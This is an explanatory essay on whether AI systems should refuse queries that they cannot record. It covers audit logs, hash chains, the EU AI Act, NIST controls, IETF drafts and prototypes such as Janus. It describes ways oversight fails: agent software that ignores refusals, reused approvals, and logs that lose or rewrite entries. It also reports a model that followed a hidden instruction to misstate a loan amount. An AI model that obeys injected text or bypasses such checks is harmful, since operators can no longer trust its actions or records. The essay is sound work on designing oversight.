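# Requiring session recording before an AI system accepts queries

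## What a recording precondition is and what the law already asks for

A recording precondition is a rule that requires an AI system to refuse any query it is not recording. The rule changes the system's behavior only when recording fails.

Suppose the disk that holds a water utility's session recordings fills up overnight and the recorder stops. In the morning, a maintenance contractor asks the utility's AI assistant which pumps have overdue inspections. If the assistant has a recording precondition, it returns an error, and the contractor waits or phones someone. Without the precondition, the assistant searches the maintenance database and gives the contractor the list, but the utility has no record of having given it out.

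The check can be loose or strict. A loose check confirms once, when the contractor signs in, that the recorder is running. A strict check runs on every query. The gateway (the software between the user and the AI model) writes the query to storage and passes it to the model only after the storage confirms the write. It may also hold back the answer until that is stored too. The strict check catches a recorder that fails mid-session, or one that keeps running but stores nothing because its disk is full. However, it makes every user wait for the storage on every query.

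A session, in what follows, is one continuous period in which an identified person or program uses an AI system. A session recording is a replayable record of the session's content: the prompts, the answers, the tool calls (requests that the AI sends to other software, such as the database search above) and sometimes the screen. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who did what in a system, and it often leaves the content out. On a day when everything works, the contractor's one query could leave any of these traces:

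| Kind of record | What it would hold for the pump query |
|---|---|
| Access log | Account c-118 signed in at 09:14:02 and signed out at 09:31:40. |
| Event log | The assistant received a query at 09:14:20, searched the maintenance database at 09:14:22 without error, and sent an answer at 09:14:25. |
| Full recording | The same times, plus the words of the question, the exact search, the rows that the database returned and the full text of the answer. |

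Access logs and event logs are both audit trails. Suppose pump 7 breaks down a week later and its inspection was overdue. The access log shows that the contractor used the assistant that morning, and the event log shows that the search ran. Only the full recording shows whether the database returned pump 7 and the assistant dropped it from the list.

Even a full recording can lack information a reviewer needs to reconstruct a decision. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, a Regulatory Review essay on AI tools that route or prioritise cases, lists what the file for one decision needs. It should contain the input, the output, the action that followed and any human edits, all with timestamps. It also needs the model version, the instructions and settings in force at the time, the origin of the inputs that mattered, and the name of whoever was responsible for review. A recording of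 the conversation supplies most of the timestamped items but may contain none of the others.

### Four properties of a log

Claims that a log is "complete" or "tamper-proof" tend to run together four properties that can fail separately.

Integrity means nobody has changed the stored records since the system wrote them. If an administrator changes "pump 7" to "pump 9" in an answer in last month's log, the log has lost its integrity.

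A log is complete if it contains everything that passed through the recording point. If a power failure erases the last ten of 500 entries, the log is incomplete, but it is still intact because the remaining 490 are exactly as the system wrote them. A recording precondition mainly affects completeness.

Coverage is the share of relevant sessions or actions that pass through a recording point. If eight of the utility's engineers reach the same model through a command-line tool that bypasses the gateway, the gateway's log can be intact and complete and still hold nothing about those eight. A precondition at the gateway does not help, because the gateway can refuse only the queries that reach it.

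Fidelity is how closely a record matches what happened. If the assistant tries to close a work order and the database rejects the change, a log entry that reads "work order closed" is false, even though it is present and unaltered.

Technical documents do not always distinguish between fidelity, completeness and integrity. A draft ISO/IEC standard on AI logging (2025) describes "validation and integrity checking" as ensuring that log data is "accurate, complete and has not been tampered with". This single list item covers all three properties, although a log can pass a check for one and fail a check for another.

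### What happens when the recorder fails

A system is fail-closed if it refuses to act when its recorder fails, and a recording precondition is a fail-closed rule for queries. A fail-open system keeps acting, but it can still leave a gap marker, which is a stored note that an action ran without its normal record, such as "09:14, one query answered, recorder unavailable". In the utility's case, the marker would have to be stored somewhere other than the disk that filled up.

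Whether a strict precondition works depends on what "stored" means. When a program writes to a file, the operating system often reports success while the data is still in memory, and a power cut at that moment erases it. A durable write survives a crash because the data has reached permanent storage. A gateway that relies on the ordinary report of success can answer ten queries, lose power, and restart with no record of any of them. The log with 490 surviving entries could have come about this way, under a rule that nominally required a record of every query.

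A hash chain protects what has already reached the log. Each entry includes a fingerprint, or hash, of the one before it: a short string that a program computes from the entry's contents and that comes out different if the contents change. Written out, the fingerprint of entry *i* is

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

where *e* is the content of the entry and *H* is the fingerprint function. If someone alters entry 212, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy inside entry 213. An insider with control of the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint and hide the change. For that reason Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, wants a party outside the organisation to hold a checkpoint, meaning a copy of some fingerprint against which an auditor can test the chain. All of this concerns integrity, and a chain can verify perfectly over a log that never received a given entry.

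### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit logging duties for AI, and they apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, or if it belongs to a type of product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The central duty is in the European Commission's *Article 12*, which requires that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logging must be able to capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor its operation.

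Article 12 requires that a system be capable of logging. Read literally, a system whose logger was down one Tuesday morning still "technically allows" logging. The article also requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a system that regularly runs without logs arguably fails to provide it. That failure would count against the system's design, but Article 12 does not require the system to refuse queries while its logger is down.

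The article also does not require session recordings. Its most detailed requirements cover remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For these systems, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It need not include input that led to no match. Even here, the law requires an event log with some content attached, and a reviewer could not replay the session from it.

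Two further articles require logs to be kept. Article 19(1), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, and they apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. They also apply only to logs that exist, so if the recorder produced nothing between midnight and noon, the gap does not breach either article as worded.

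The Act requires people to stop using a system in some circumstances, but it does not address logging failure. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use when it has reason to think that the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it, even when used according to its instructions. Article 26(8) forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database, which is a true precondition, though for registration rather than recording. When police use biometric identification to search stored footage, Article 26(10) allows the authorisation to follow within 48 hours.

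A refusal rule could still gain legal force indirectly, through a provider's instructions. Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take measures to use a high-risk system in accordance with its instructions. If a provider chose to include an instruction not to run the system while logging is down, a deployer that ran it anyway would be answerable under the Act.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's chart *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Its recitals attribute the postponement to delays in technical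 standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance.

The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private firm's system that launches in 2027 and never changes much may therefore never have to comply with Article 12.

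These rules probably wouldn't cover the pump assistant. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, but the amendment narrows what counts as one. Its seventh recital excludes systems used only for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or efficiency, and looking up inspection dates sounds like user assistance. A recording precondition for the utility's contractors would therefore probably be the utility's own choice, not a requirement of these rules.

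The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, require operators under its supervision to retain any data and documents it deems necessary to assess compliance. That power applies to records that exist. An official answer on failed loggers is more likely to come from the guidelines that the Commission must write on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 12.

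Zhao complains more broadly that Article 12 requires recording without saying which records would settle a particular claim about a system, or who should write them. A deployer could satisfy the article with a log that the AI system's own software writes, and an auditor would then have no independent record to compare it with.

### The draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and two are on the way. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard lays the technical groundwork, while the European one adds the mapping to the Act that creates a "presumption of conformity". Once the EU has cited such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that it meets the matching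 legal requirement.

Neither standard was finished when Zhao checked in September 2026. National bodies had been voting on the final draft of ISO/IEC 24970 (stage 50.20) since 28 August. The European draft was under approval. It had been out for comment from 28 May to 27 July, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute.

The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 comes closer than the Act to addressing what happens when a recorder fails. It requires a system's technical documentation to specify how failures are handled, and its example is how the AI system reacts when the log's memory overflows, much like the utility's full disk. But the draft only requires the provider to document the reaction, so a provider could comply whether the system stops or carries on. The draft also has a clause on monitoring the logging component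 for anomalies.

Elsewhere the draft leaves much to organisations' judgement. They choose which events to log according to risk, and log the relevant inputs and outputs as often as is technically feasible and as the risk requires. The draft acknowledges that logging has costs and can slow the system down. Requiring a record of every query before the model receives it would be much stricter.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the German electrical engineering association, lists the topics of the European draft: how to implement logging, how to identify the relevant events, what providers and deployers need for monitoring, what the instructions for use should contain, and special provisions for remote biometric identification. The list does not include refusing queries when logging fails. The item on instructions for use is still worth watching, because a provider's refusal rule could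 come to bind deployers through those instructions.

General computer security standards do include halting a system when its audit logging fails, so the idea was available when these texts were drafted.

### Federal records in the United States

American federal agencies must instead determine whether an AI prompt is a "federal record" that they have to preserve. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt is likely to be a record if the agency has captured and saved it in its own system and has either circulated it or used it for official purposes beyond someone's personal convenience. Much the same test applies to outputs and audit trails. An audit trail becomes a record when an agency captures it and uses it for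 official business, such as an investigation.

An agency has not necessarily "received" text that only sits on the servers of an outside service such as ChatGPT or Claude. The text may count as received when someone downloads it or otherwise captures it in an agency system for official use. An agency can also decide that it needs certain prompts. In the memorandum's example, staff who answer freedom-of-information requests may be required to save the prompts they used to search the files with AI, in case the agency later has to describe the search in a legal declaration.

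Records that contractors make on an agency's behalf also count. If the pump query were made at a federal dam, it could be a federal record, provided someone saved it and the agency relied on it. If the recorder is down and nothing is saved, there is little to which the test can apply. But the statute requires agencies to "make" as well as preserve adequate documentation of their decisions and essential transactions, so an agency that bases an important decision on an AI's answer must still document the decision, though not necessarily by recording the session. The memorandum allows agencies to destroy some prompts that do qualify, either as "transitory" records once nobody needs them or as "intermediary" records once a later record has replaced them.

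Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". The National Archives and Records Administration notes in a memorandum that some newer AI products let the user switch the audit trail on or off, and that a trail an employee switches on only as a memory aid is likely to be a personal file. A recording precondition would take that choice away from the user. The memorandum does not call for one, and it expressly sets no policy on AI governance or security, so an agency that wants its assistants to refuse unrecorded queries has to write the rule itself.

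## The case for refusing queries that cannot be recorded

Supporters of a recording precondition argue that nobody can properly review an action that left no record. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the example of an AI agent that may issue refunds. A policy decision point, the service that decides whether an agent's tool call may run, allows a refund of $450, and the agent pays it. A moment later, the database that holds the log crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart, the log's hash chain still verifies because losing the latest entries only shortens it. An auditor then cannot find out on whose authority the agent paid.

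"Nobody can review it" is a little too strong for refunds, because the bank would still have a record of the payment. That record would not show who or what authorised the payment, or why. The loss of evidence is worse when the AI system only gives out information. In the pump example, the contractor's memory may be the only evidence of the answer.

Another argument is that software that enforces the rule does not depend on people remembering to turn recording on, or on programmers remembering to check that it worked. A design note for an AI extension to TYPO3, a website management system, describes a case where that check was missing. The extension already stopped a run if a tool had changed something and the log could not store that step. But when a person approved a destructive tool call, the extension tried to record the approval and then ran the tool without checking that the record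 had been saved. A destructive call could then run with no record of who had approved it.

Even when software enforces the rule, someone has to remember to turn it on. By default, the product that Shaw tested lets a call run and leaves a gap marker when the policy decision point doesn't respond. An administrator has to select the fail-closed setting.

Supporters also expect people to behave more carefully when they know they are being recorded. The main experiments on recording first do not test this, because Shaw, Beshane (2026, *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*) and Arslan (2026, *Janus*) all tested software without human users. Even if the claim is true, it mostly supports recording people and telling them so, which a fail-open system also does whenever its recorder works. Refusal makes a difference when someone knows the recorder is down, or can bring it down by filling its disk,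 because it stops them from getting an unrecorded session.

### The gate, step by step

A strict gate for the utility's assistant would work as follows.

1. **Identify the user.** The gateway checks the contractor's sign-in and attaches account c-118 to the session.
2. **Start the recorder.** The recorder opens a new session and writes an opening record.
3. **Confirm a durable write.** The gateway waits until the storage confirms that the opening record has reached the disk. If no confirmation comes, the session does not begin.
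4. **Accept the query.** The gateway writes the contractor's question to storage, waits for confirmation again, and only then passes the question to the model.
5. **Record the answer before releasing it.** The gateway stores the model's full answer and then shows it to the contractor. A gateway that displays answers word by word has to store each piece before displaying it.
6. **Close and seal the session.** When the contractor signs out, the recorder writes a closing record that fixes what the session contained.

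Shaw's system uses the same order for agents' tool calls. It checks that its policy is up to date, reads the agent's recent activity, looks up the tool, evaluates the policy, and checks approvals and budgets. It then commits the decision to the log before building a response. If the commit fails, the system has no response to send, and the agent's software receives the standard "service unavailable" web error. Shaw's log holds decisions about tool calls, but the same sequence would work for a person's queries.

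For the opening and closing records there is a detailed proposal in Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The opening record should list the tools that the agent may use and include a fingerprint of its configuration. It should also disclose whether the agent writes its own log or an independent component does. The closing record contains a fingerprint of the whole session:

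$$s = H(h_0 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, h_{N-1})$$

Here *h₀* to *h*ₙ₋₁ (with *n* = *N*) are the fingerprints of all the records before the closing one, and the bars mean the program joins them end to end before computing *H*. The closing record should also contain the number of records. If a crash later erases the last ten records before the closing one, the seal will no longer match the remaining records.

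The seal helps only if the closing record survives. Sharif calls a session without a closing record "orphaned" and wants monitoring software to add a substitute that marks the session as failed. Sharif also advises storing session fingerprints in a separate system that only accepts additions, to guard against an insider who rewrites the log. Another IETF draft has the controlling software sign a record of every governance event in a session. This record is generated automatically when the session closes.

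Sharif's format is an audit trail, not a session recording, because it stores fingerprints of inputs and outputs and forbids storing their raw text, mainly for privacy. A reviewer could use it to confirm that a saved transcript is genuine, but could not read the contractor's question from it. Beshane's prototype also leaves out the prompt. To make sessions replayable, an organisation would have to keep the text in a second store, which Sharif allows, and the gate would have to wait for a durable write there too.

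### Why the write has to come first

Beshane argues that a system cannot answer before any durable write and also guarantee that the evidence survives a crash. The argument depends on the order of three events:

- *A*: the system gives its decision to the caller.
- *W*: the record reaches the operating system's memory.
- *S*: the operating system confirms that the record has reached permanent storage.

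If *A* comes first, a crash immediately afterwards leaves the caller with a decision and the system with no record of it. Working through the other orders gives this table:

| Order of events | The program crashes just after *A* | The power fails just after *A* |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, *W*, *S* | Record lost | Record lost |
| *W*, *A*, *S* | Record survives | Record lost |
| *W*, *S*, *A* | Record survives | Record survives |

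In the middle row, the operating system keeps running after the program crashes and can still write the record to disk unless the power fails. Only the last order preserves the record through both failures. Faster logging software can shorten the interval between *A* and *S*, but as long as *A* comes before *S*, a crash during that interval can still lose the record.

PostgreSQL, the database that Shaw's system uses, has a faster setting that reports a write as complete before the data reaches the disk. Shaw notes the documentation's warning against using that setting when a client will act outside the database on the assumption that the transaction will be preserved. Releasing an AI system's answer is such an action, because nobody can take the answer back if the record disappears.

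Beshane's prototype lets the caller choose whether to wait for a durable record. In its "buffered" mode, it answers after *W* and returns a signed receipt stating that the record is not yet durable. In its two synchronised modes, it waits for *S* and returns a receipt stating that the record is durable. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests, because skipping the failed entry would leave a gap in the numbering that later recovery would have to hide or reject. After a restart, it discards an entry that the crash left half-written at the end of a file, but it refuses to open a log with a missing number or a damaged complete entry.

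The argument has limits, some of which Beshane points out. The operating system's confirmation is only as reliable as the hardware and software under it. Arslan warns, for example, that the virtual disk used in some of the Janus speed tests may confirm writes that it has not made permanent. Even a permanent record is lost if the only disk holding it is lost. The argument also shows only that the guarantee requires waiting. Whether the guarantee is worth the delay and the refused queries depends on how often recorders fail and how much the missing records would have mattered.

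### How often to check

A third option, a heartbeat, checks the recorder at a fixed interval, which is stricter than checking only at sign-in and looser than checking on every query.

Suppose the contractor's session lasts from 09:00 to 09:30, with one query halfway through each minute, 30 in all. At 09:12:00, with 12 queries recorded and 18 still to come, the recorder's disk fills up. The recorder program keeps running but stores nothing more. The heartbeats run every five minutes, starting at 09:00.

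| Type of check | Answered without a record | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at sign-in | 18 | 0 |
| Heartbeat that asks whether the recorder program is running | 18 | 0 |
| Heartbeat that writes a test record to disk | 3 | 15 |
| Durable write on every query | 0 | 18 |

The first heartbeat is no better than the check at sign-in, because the program is running. The second heartbeat detects the full disk at 09:15, after three unrecorded answers. It could still miss the problem for a while if the disk had room for a small test record but not for a full answer.

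If queries arrive at a rate of *λ* and the heartbeat interval is *T*, up to about *λT* queries can go unrecorded after the recorder fails, or *λT*/2 on average if it fails at a random moment. For the contractor, who sends one query a minute, that is at most five queries and 2.5 on average. An AI agent that makes two tool calls a second could make 600 unrecorded calls in the same five minutes. Agents may therefore need a much shorter heartbeat interval than people do.

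Heartbeats can also miss an outage. If the disk fills up after the 09:10 heartbeat and someone frees up space at 09:14, the 09:10 and 09:15 heartbeats both succeed. Two queries sent while the disk was full would go unrecorded without triggering an alarm. A system that checked recording on every query would refuse those two and accept the next.

*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026), another IETF draft, advises against writing heartbeats into the session's log as a way to detect failures. If parties must keep repeating a record to show that they are still running, a missing record could mean either that a party has failed or that the matter ended and the final record was lost. The draft would leave tracking who is still running to a separate mechanism.

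Even if the gateway checks that recording works before accepting each query, recording can fail while the assistant is working. Suppose the 09:11:30 query takes the assistant 40 seconds. The gateway has stored the question, but the disk is full when the answer is ready at 09:12:10. A gateway that follows step 5 withholds the answer, and the contractor sees an error. But if the assistant closed a work order in the maintenance database at 09:12:05, withholding the answer does not reopen it. If an assistant can change things, the gateway also has to check that recording works before each tool call.

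### Precedents in security standards and databases

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main American catalogue of security measures. Its control AU-5 covers failures of audit logging, including running out of log storage. An organisation must alert designated people within a set time, then take whatever further actions it has chosen. NIST's examples range from shutting the system down to overwriting the oldest records, and an organisation may choose to do nothing beyond the alert.

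A stricter optional addition, AU-5(4), requires the system to shut down fully or partly, or continue with reduced functions, when specified logging failures occur, unless it has another way to log. NIST notes that a full shutdown may be out of proportion to the failure when an organisation's core work depends on the system. For the utility, a partial shutdown could mean that the assistant refuses queries while staff can still use the maintenance database.

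AU-5(3) is in some ways closer to a recording precondition. Under this addition, a system rejects or delays network traffic above a threshold that reflects how much its log can store. The system turns requests away because it could not log them, but otherwise keeps running.

Few organisations have to adopt these additions by default. FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, has three classes of default requirements, called baselines. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* includes the basic AU-5 control in all three classes but leaves out AU-5(3) and AU-5(4). CSF Tools' reference page *AU-5* also marks both as outside every baseline.

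A separate control, AU-14, covers session recording. As reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-14 Session Audit*, it requires the ability to record, view, hear or log the content of a user's session in circumstances that the organisation defines. An addition to it, AU-14(1), requires these session audits to start automatically when the system starts up. An organisation could come close to requiring recording before queries are accepted by combining AU-14(1) with AU-5(4) and treating the session recorder as part of its audit logging.

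The guidance on AU-14 calls for session auditing in well-defined situations, such as when an organisation suspects a particular person, rather than for everyone all the time, because recording can slow systems down. It also calls for consulting lawyers and privacy officials. AU-14 is a precedent for having a session recorder, but requiring a recording of every query goes well beyond it.

Databases offer more specific precedents. Microsoft's *AuditFailureActionType Enum* lists three settings for what happens when an audit fails: continue, fail the operation, or shut down the server. Microsoft explains in older documentation for its SQL Server database that under "FailOperation" the user's operation fails and the audit loses no events. This setting is almost exactly a recording precondition for database operations, because it refuses any operation the database cannot record but keeps the server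 running.

A US Defense Information Systems Agency rule, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), requires that SQL Server, if its audit feature is in use, be set to shut down when auditing fails. Any other setting counts as a violation. Read literally, that includes the setting that fails only the affected operation, even though no event would go missing. The rule does not apply if the system's documentation gives availability priority over a complete audit trail, so an organisation that wants to keep its database running through an audit failure must put that decision in writing beforehand.

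Some AI products already apply the same principle to approvals. Fruxon, which sells a platform for AI agents, describes recording a human decision on a sensitive tool call as "a precondition, not a side effect". The record covers only that decision, which is much less than the whole session.

### Internet drafts that put the record first

In 2026, several authors proposed to the IETF that agents' actions should be recorded before they happen. Their proposals are individual drafts, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has not adopted them as standards.

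Sharif's draft labels each record by whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. An earlier version required no particular order, and Sharif explains that a log written entirely afterwards could satisfy it without showing that any check had ever stopped an action. The August revision requires a record before execution for any decision to deny an action or refer it to a human. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires one for any action that changes something outside the agent, moves money or hands work to another agent. A second record then describes the outcome. According to Shaw, the November revision also requires a prior record for denied and high-risk actions, and adds signed statements about completeness.

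The pump query would probably fall outside these rules, because searching a database changes nothing. Payments and database changes are more dangerous, so starting with them makes sense. But they also tend to leave traces in other systems, while an answer that only discloses information may leave none. The draft is also not fully fail-closed. If a crash prevents the agent from producing a record, the agent must add an entry documenting the gap once it resumes.

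*AgentLedger PoB* (Dembowski, 2026) also requires a record of each policy decision before the action runs. The draft claims that a record of a denial proves the agent was blocked, and that the absence of such a record proves nobody consulted the policy. The first claim holds only if the agent had no way to act despite the denial. The second holds only if the log cannot lose entries, since otherwise a missing record may be a lost one.

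B's draft explains the second condition. In what B calls a fail-closed plane, the component that decides also enforces the decision, so an agent can reach the tool only through that component. In an advisory deployment, the agent's software receives the decision but could ignore it, so a record of a denial does not show whether the action happened.

B also points out that two matching records do not show which came first. Even if the gateway's log and the database's log both contain the contractor's search, the gateway could have written its entry afterwards. Timestamps do not prove the order if the party that wrote the record also controls the clock. B proposes making the action depend on something that did not exist before the decision. For the pump query, the gateway would store the question and then issue an unpredictable code, and the database would refuse any search without one. If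 the database's log contains the code, the search must have come after the code was issued.

Each code must be valid only once, or a single recorded query could cover any number of unrecorded searches. It must also expire, or someone could use it long after the circumstances that justified it had changed. The gateway must issue the code only after the durable write, to prove that the record came first.

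An IETF draft on "intent declarations" requires more information in the record made before an agent acts. Before each step, the agent must declare what it is about to do. The software that controls the agent records the declaration in a tamper-evident log and checks that the action matches it.

Other proposals do not require recording to start before a query is accepted. The IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026) covers only records made after the event and leaves declarations made beforehand to related work, as a separate problem.

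### Janus: holding an action until its record is safe

Arslan's Janus is an open-source system that applies the record-first rule to agents' tool calls. It writes each proposed action and the decision on it to a signed, hash-chained log before the action can take effect. If the decision needs a person's approval, that approval is also logged first. The rules for allowing an action depend only on the log's contents, so an auditor with a copy of the log and one public key can recompute every decision without running the AI model. Arslan tested the design by repeatedly killing its processes, including the one that writes the log.

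How firmly Janus enforces the rule depends on how the agent connects to its tools. In one arrangement, the agent can reach the tool server only through a proxy, which holds each action until its record is durable. In the other, which is advisory in B's terms, the agent's own software asks Janus for permission and then carries out the action itself. Janus still stores the decision first, but the software could ignore a refusal. If it made a payment that Janus had refused, the log would show the payment as refused, and only the payment system's own records would show that the money had moved.

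Arslan used the second arrangement to test Janus with a real AI model in a simulated lending office. The model processed 50 invented loan applications, and the office's limit was €5,000 per loan. Arslan ran each application twice on the same model outputs, once with Janus and once without. When the model's instructions stated the limit, the model declined every application over it, so the office paid none of them in either run. When only the policy contained the limit, the model approved six loans that were too large. The office paid all six without Janus and none with it.

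This result is weak evidence for recording as a safeguard. A separate program in Janus stopped the payments by comparing each amount with the limit. Arslan acknowledges that the plain agent would also have refused all six if it had contained the same three-line rule. Beyond that rule, Janus added a signed record of the model's reasons, the facts of each case and the reason for refusal, all written before the decision.

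A record made in advance can also be wrong. One application in the test was for €40,000 but contained a hidden instruction to report €4,000, and the model reported €4,000. Arslan then replaced the model's lending decision with automatic approval, to see what Janus would stop on its own. Janus approved the loan at the false amount, because its rules use the amount in the log. The log was intact and the entry was made on time, but the entry was not faithful to the application.

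While designing the experiment, Arslan also found a flaw in Janus that the system's own audit had missed. Janus linked a person's approval to an attempt at an action, not to the exact action proposed, so an agent could get approval for a payment of 100 and then use it for a payment of 1,000,000. Arslan's first fix could be bypassed in five ways. Janus now ties each approval to the specific proposal the person saw.

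Gateways often add instructions or retrieved documents to a user's question before sending it to the model. If the gateway stores the question before adding this material, every query has a durable record, but none of the records contains the full text that the model received. To avoid this, the gateway has to store the final version and send exactly that version to the model.

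## The case for answering anyway and marking the gap

Opponents of a recording precondition agree that records matter, but they don't want a recording failure to stop the work. Under their rule, the utility's assistant would answer the contractor while the recorder was down and mark the gap in the record.

Their main argument is that refusal does harm at once, while a missing record does harm only if someone later needs it. Suppose refusing a query costs *c*, a missing record would cost *v* if someone needed it, and the probability of that is *q*. Refusing is then the better choice only if

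$$q \cdot v > c$$

For the pump query, *c* may be the inconvenience of a phone call. For a hospital pharmacist checking a dose during a resuscitation, or a plant operator asking which valve isolates a leak, *c* could be a life. Investigators often review emergencies, so *q* may be high in these cases too, but few people would accept a preventable death to get a complete record of it.

A recording requirement can also block incident-response teams when the fault they are trying to fix is the one that stopped the recorder. Unix administrators faced a similar problem with sudo, a command that lets approved users run other commands with administrator rights and can record what they do. If sudo stops working because its log disk is full, an administrator might need sudo to clear that disk. Santana (2016), in *sudoreplay "best practice" questions*, asked how to keep sudo working when its log directory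 was full or out of reach. Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, pointed to a new setting that lets it carry on when it cannot write the log, and Santana replied that this was exactly what the team needed.

That exchange shows that at least one organisation wanted its tools to keep working when logging failed, but it doesn't show how much harm a lockout does. The hospital and plant examples are hypothetical, and their force depends on how heavily staff rely on the assistant and what they can use instead. For example, a control room with printed valve diagrams loses much less than one without them.

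A recorder that can halt the service gives attackers another way to halt it. Anyone with an ordinary account could paste huge documents into the utility's assistant until the recordings filled the disk, and a strict gate would then refuse everyone. Similar weaknesses have been found in real software, though the two examples here are not reported attacks. NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for AI agents, used to hang if the program it was recording planted a named pipe (a special file that can keep a reader waiting) in the recording's folder. It now removes such files and notes that it found them (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, *NovaFabric*, 2026). The policy decision point that Shaw tested handles at most 64 requests at once per worker process and turns the rest away, so a flood from one agent could shut out others.

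Refusal may also push people towards tools that record nothing. If the utility's assistant keeps returning errors, staff may turn to a chatbot on their own phones, entirely outside the recording system. This prediction is more plausible for some uses than others. A personal chatbot can draft an email or explain an error code, but it cannot search the maintenance database for overdue inspections. An organisation could test the prediction by comparing traffic to outside chatbots during recorder outages with traffic on ordinary days.

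### Designs that keep working

NovaFabric follows the rule that recording must never block the agent. When the recorder hits an error, such as a full disk, it logs the error and passes through the result of the agent's call unchanged. It writes the number of dropped records to a health file, which it stores with the recording and covers with the recording's fingerprints.

Following this rule takes more than catching errors, because a recorder can hold up the work without failing. An earlier version of the recorder read each web response to the end to note its size, so when an AI model sent its answer piece by piece, the agent received nothing until the last piece had arrived. The recorder now notes the size only if it can find it without waiting, and otherwise leaves the field empty.

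NovaFabric has stricter rules for the evidence itself. In its version for computing clusters, the software that collects the records does not forward a batch it cannot sign. The agents keep running in the meantime, and their records stay on a local disk.

PayPal's AI gateway, which carries requests from more than 12,000 developers to models from several vendors, keeps running when the service that collects metrics breaks. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026) say they asked, for every component, what should happen to a request if that component breaks. For metrics, they concluded that "a telemetry outage must never become a traffic outage". The gateway does refuse a request if it cannot check the user's access, or if it cannot screen the prompt for personal data when the rules require it.

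The gateway also carries customer-support phone calls that last up to half an hour, so interruptions do more harm. When the engineers replace a server, they leave the old one running for up to an hour so that calls don't drop. A strict recording rule that cut off calls in progress would cause the interruptions they are trying to prevent. However, PayPal's record of each request covers the caller, the model, the amount of text and the cost, not the conversation. PayPal uses this audit trail mostly for billing and analysis, so the engineers' choice is weak evidence for how to handle recordings that an organisation needs for judging someone's conduct.

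Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that evaluates policies, also answers without waiting for its log. It uploads decisions in batches. If the server rejects a batch, OPA requeues it and waits longer before trying again, according to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*. The sample settings in Open Policy Agent's *Configuration* leave 300 to 600 seconds between uploads. OPA keeps the waiting decisions in memory, so a crash could erase up to about ten minutes of them, or more if earlier uploads had failed.

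If the memory set aside for the log fills up, OPA drops the oldest events, as Shaw notes. A long outage can therefore erase the record of how it began. Administrators can also cap the number of events per second, and OPA drops any above the cap. Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration* describes a commercial version of OPA that instead makes callers wait once its buffer, about 500 megabytes by default, is full.

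In a draft to the IETF, which Shaw summarises, Liu and Ni discuss hooks, the points where other software can observe or step into an agent's run. They recommend that hooks which only observe should generally fail open. A plausible reason is that an observing hook cannot stop an action when it is working, so it would be odd if it could stop one by breaking. Supporters of a recording precondition would reply that their hook does more than observe, because they want recording to be a condition of acting.

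### What a gap marker contains

A reviewer can learn little from a marker that reads "09:14, one query answered, recorder unavailable". A fuller marker for the pump query might contain these fields.

| Field | Example | Use to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | q-20417 | Finds the same request in other systems' logs |
| Account and time | c-118, 09:14:20 | Shows whom to ask |
| Action | Search of the maintenance database | Shows what kind of access took place |
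| Cause | Storage did not confirm the write | Separates a full disk from a network fault |
| Rule applied | Read-only searches may continue | Shows whether the assistant was allowed to go on |
| Fingerprint of the question | A short string | Tests whether a copy of the question is genuine |

The fingerprint is useful only if someone, such as the contractor, saved the text of the question.

Oathpost, the system that Shaw tested, writes its markers on the agent's side, because the policy decision point may be unreachable. In its fail-open mode, a tool call goes through these steps when the decision point is down:

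1. The client library, which wraps each of the agent's tools, asks for a decision and waits up to two seconds for the answer.
2. If no answer comes, it looks up the failure rule for the agent's role.
3. It writes a marker labelled "ungoverned action" to a local journal and flushes the journal to disk.
4. It runs the tool call.
5. It delivers the marker to a central collector later.

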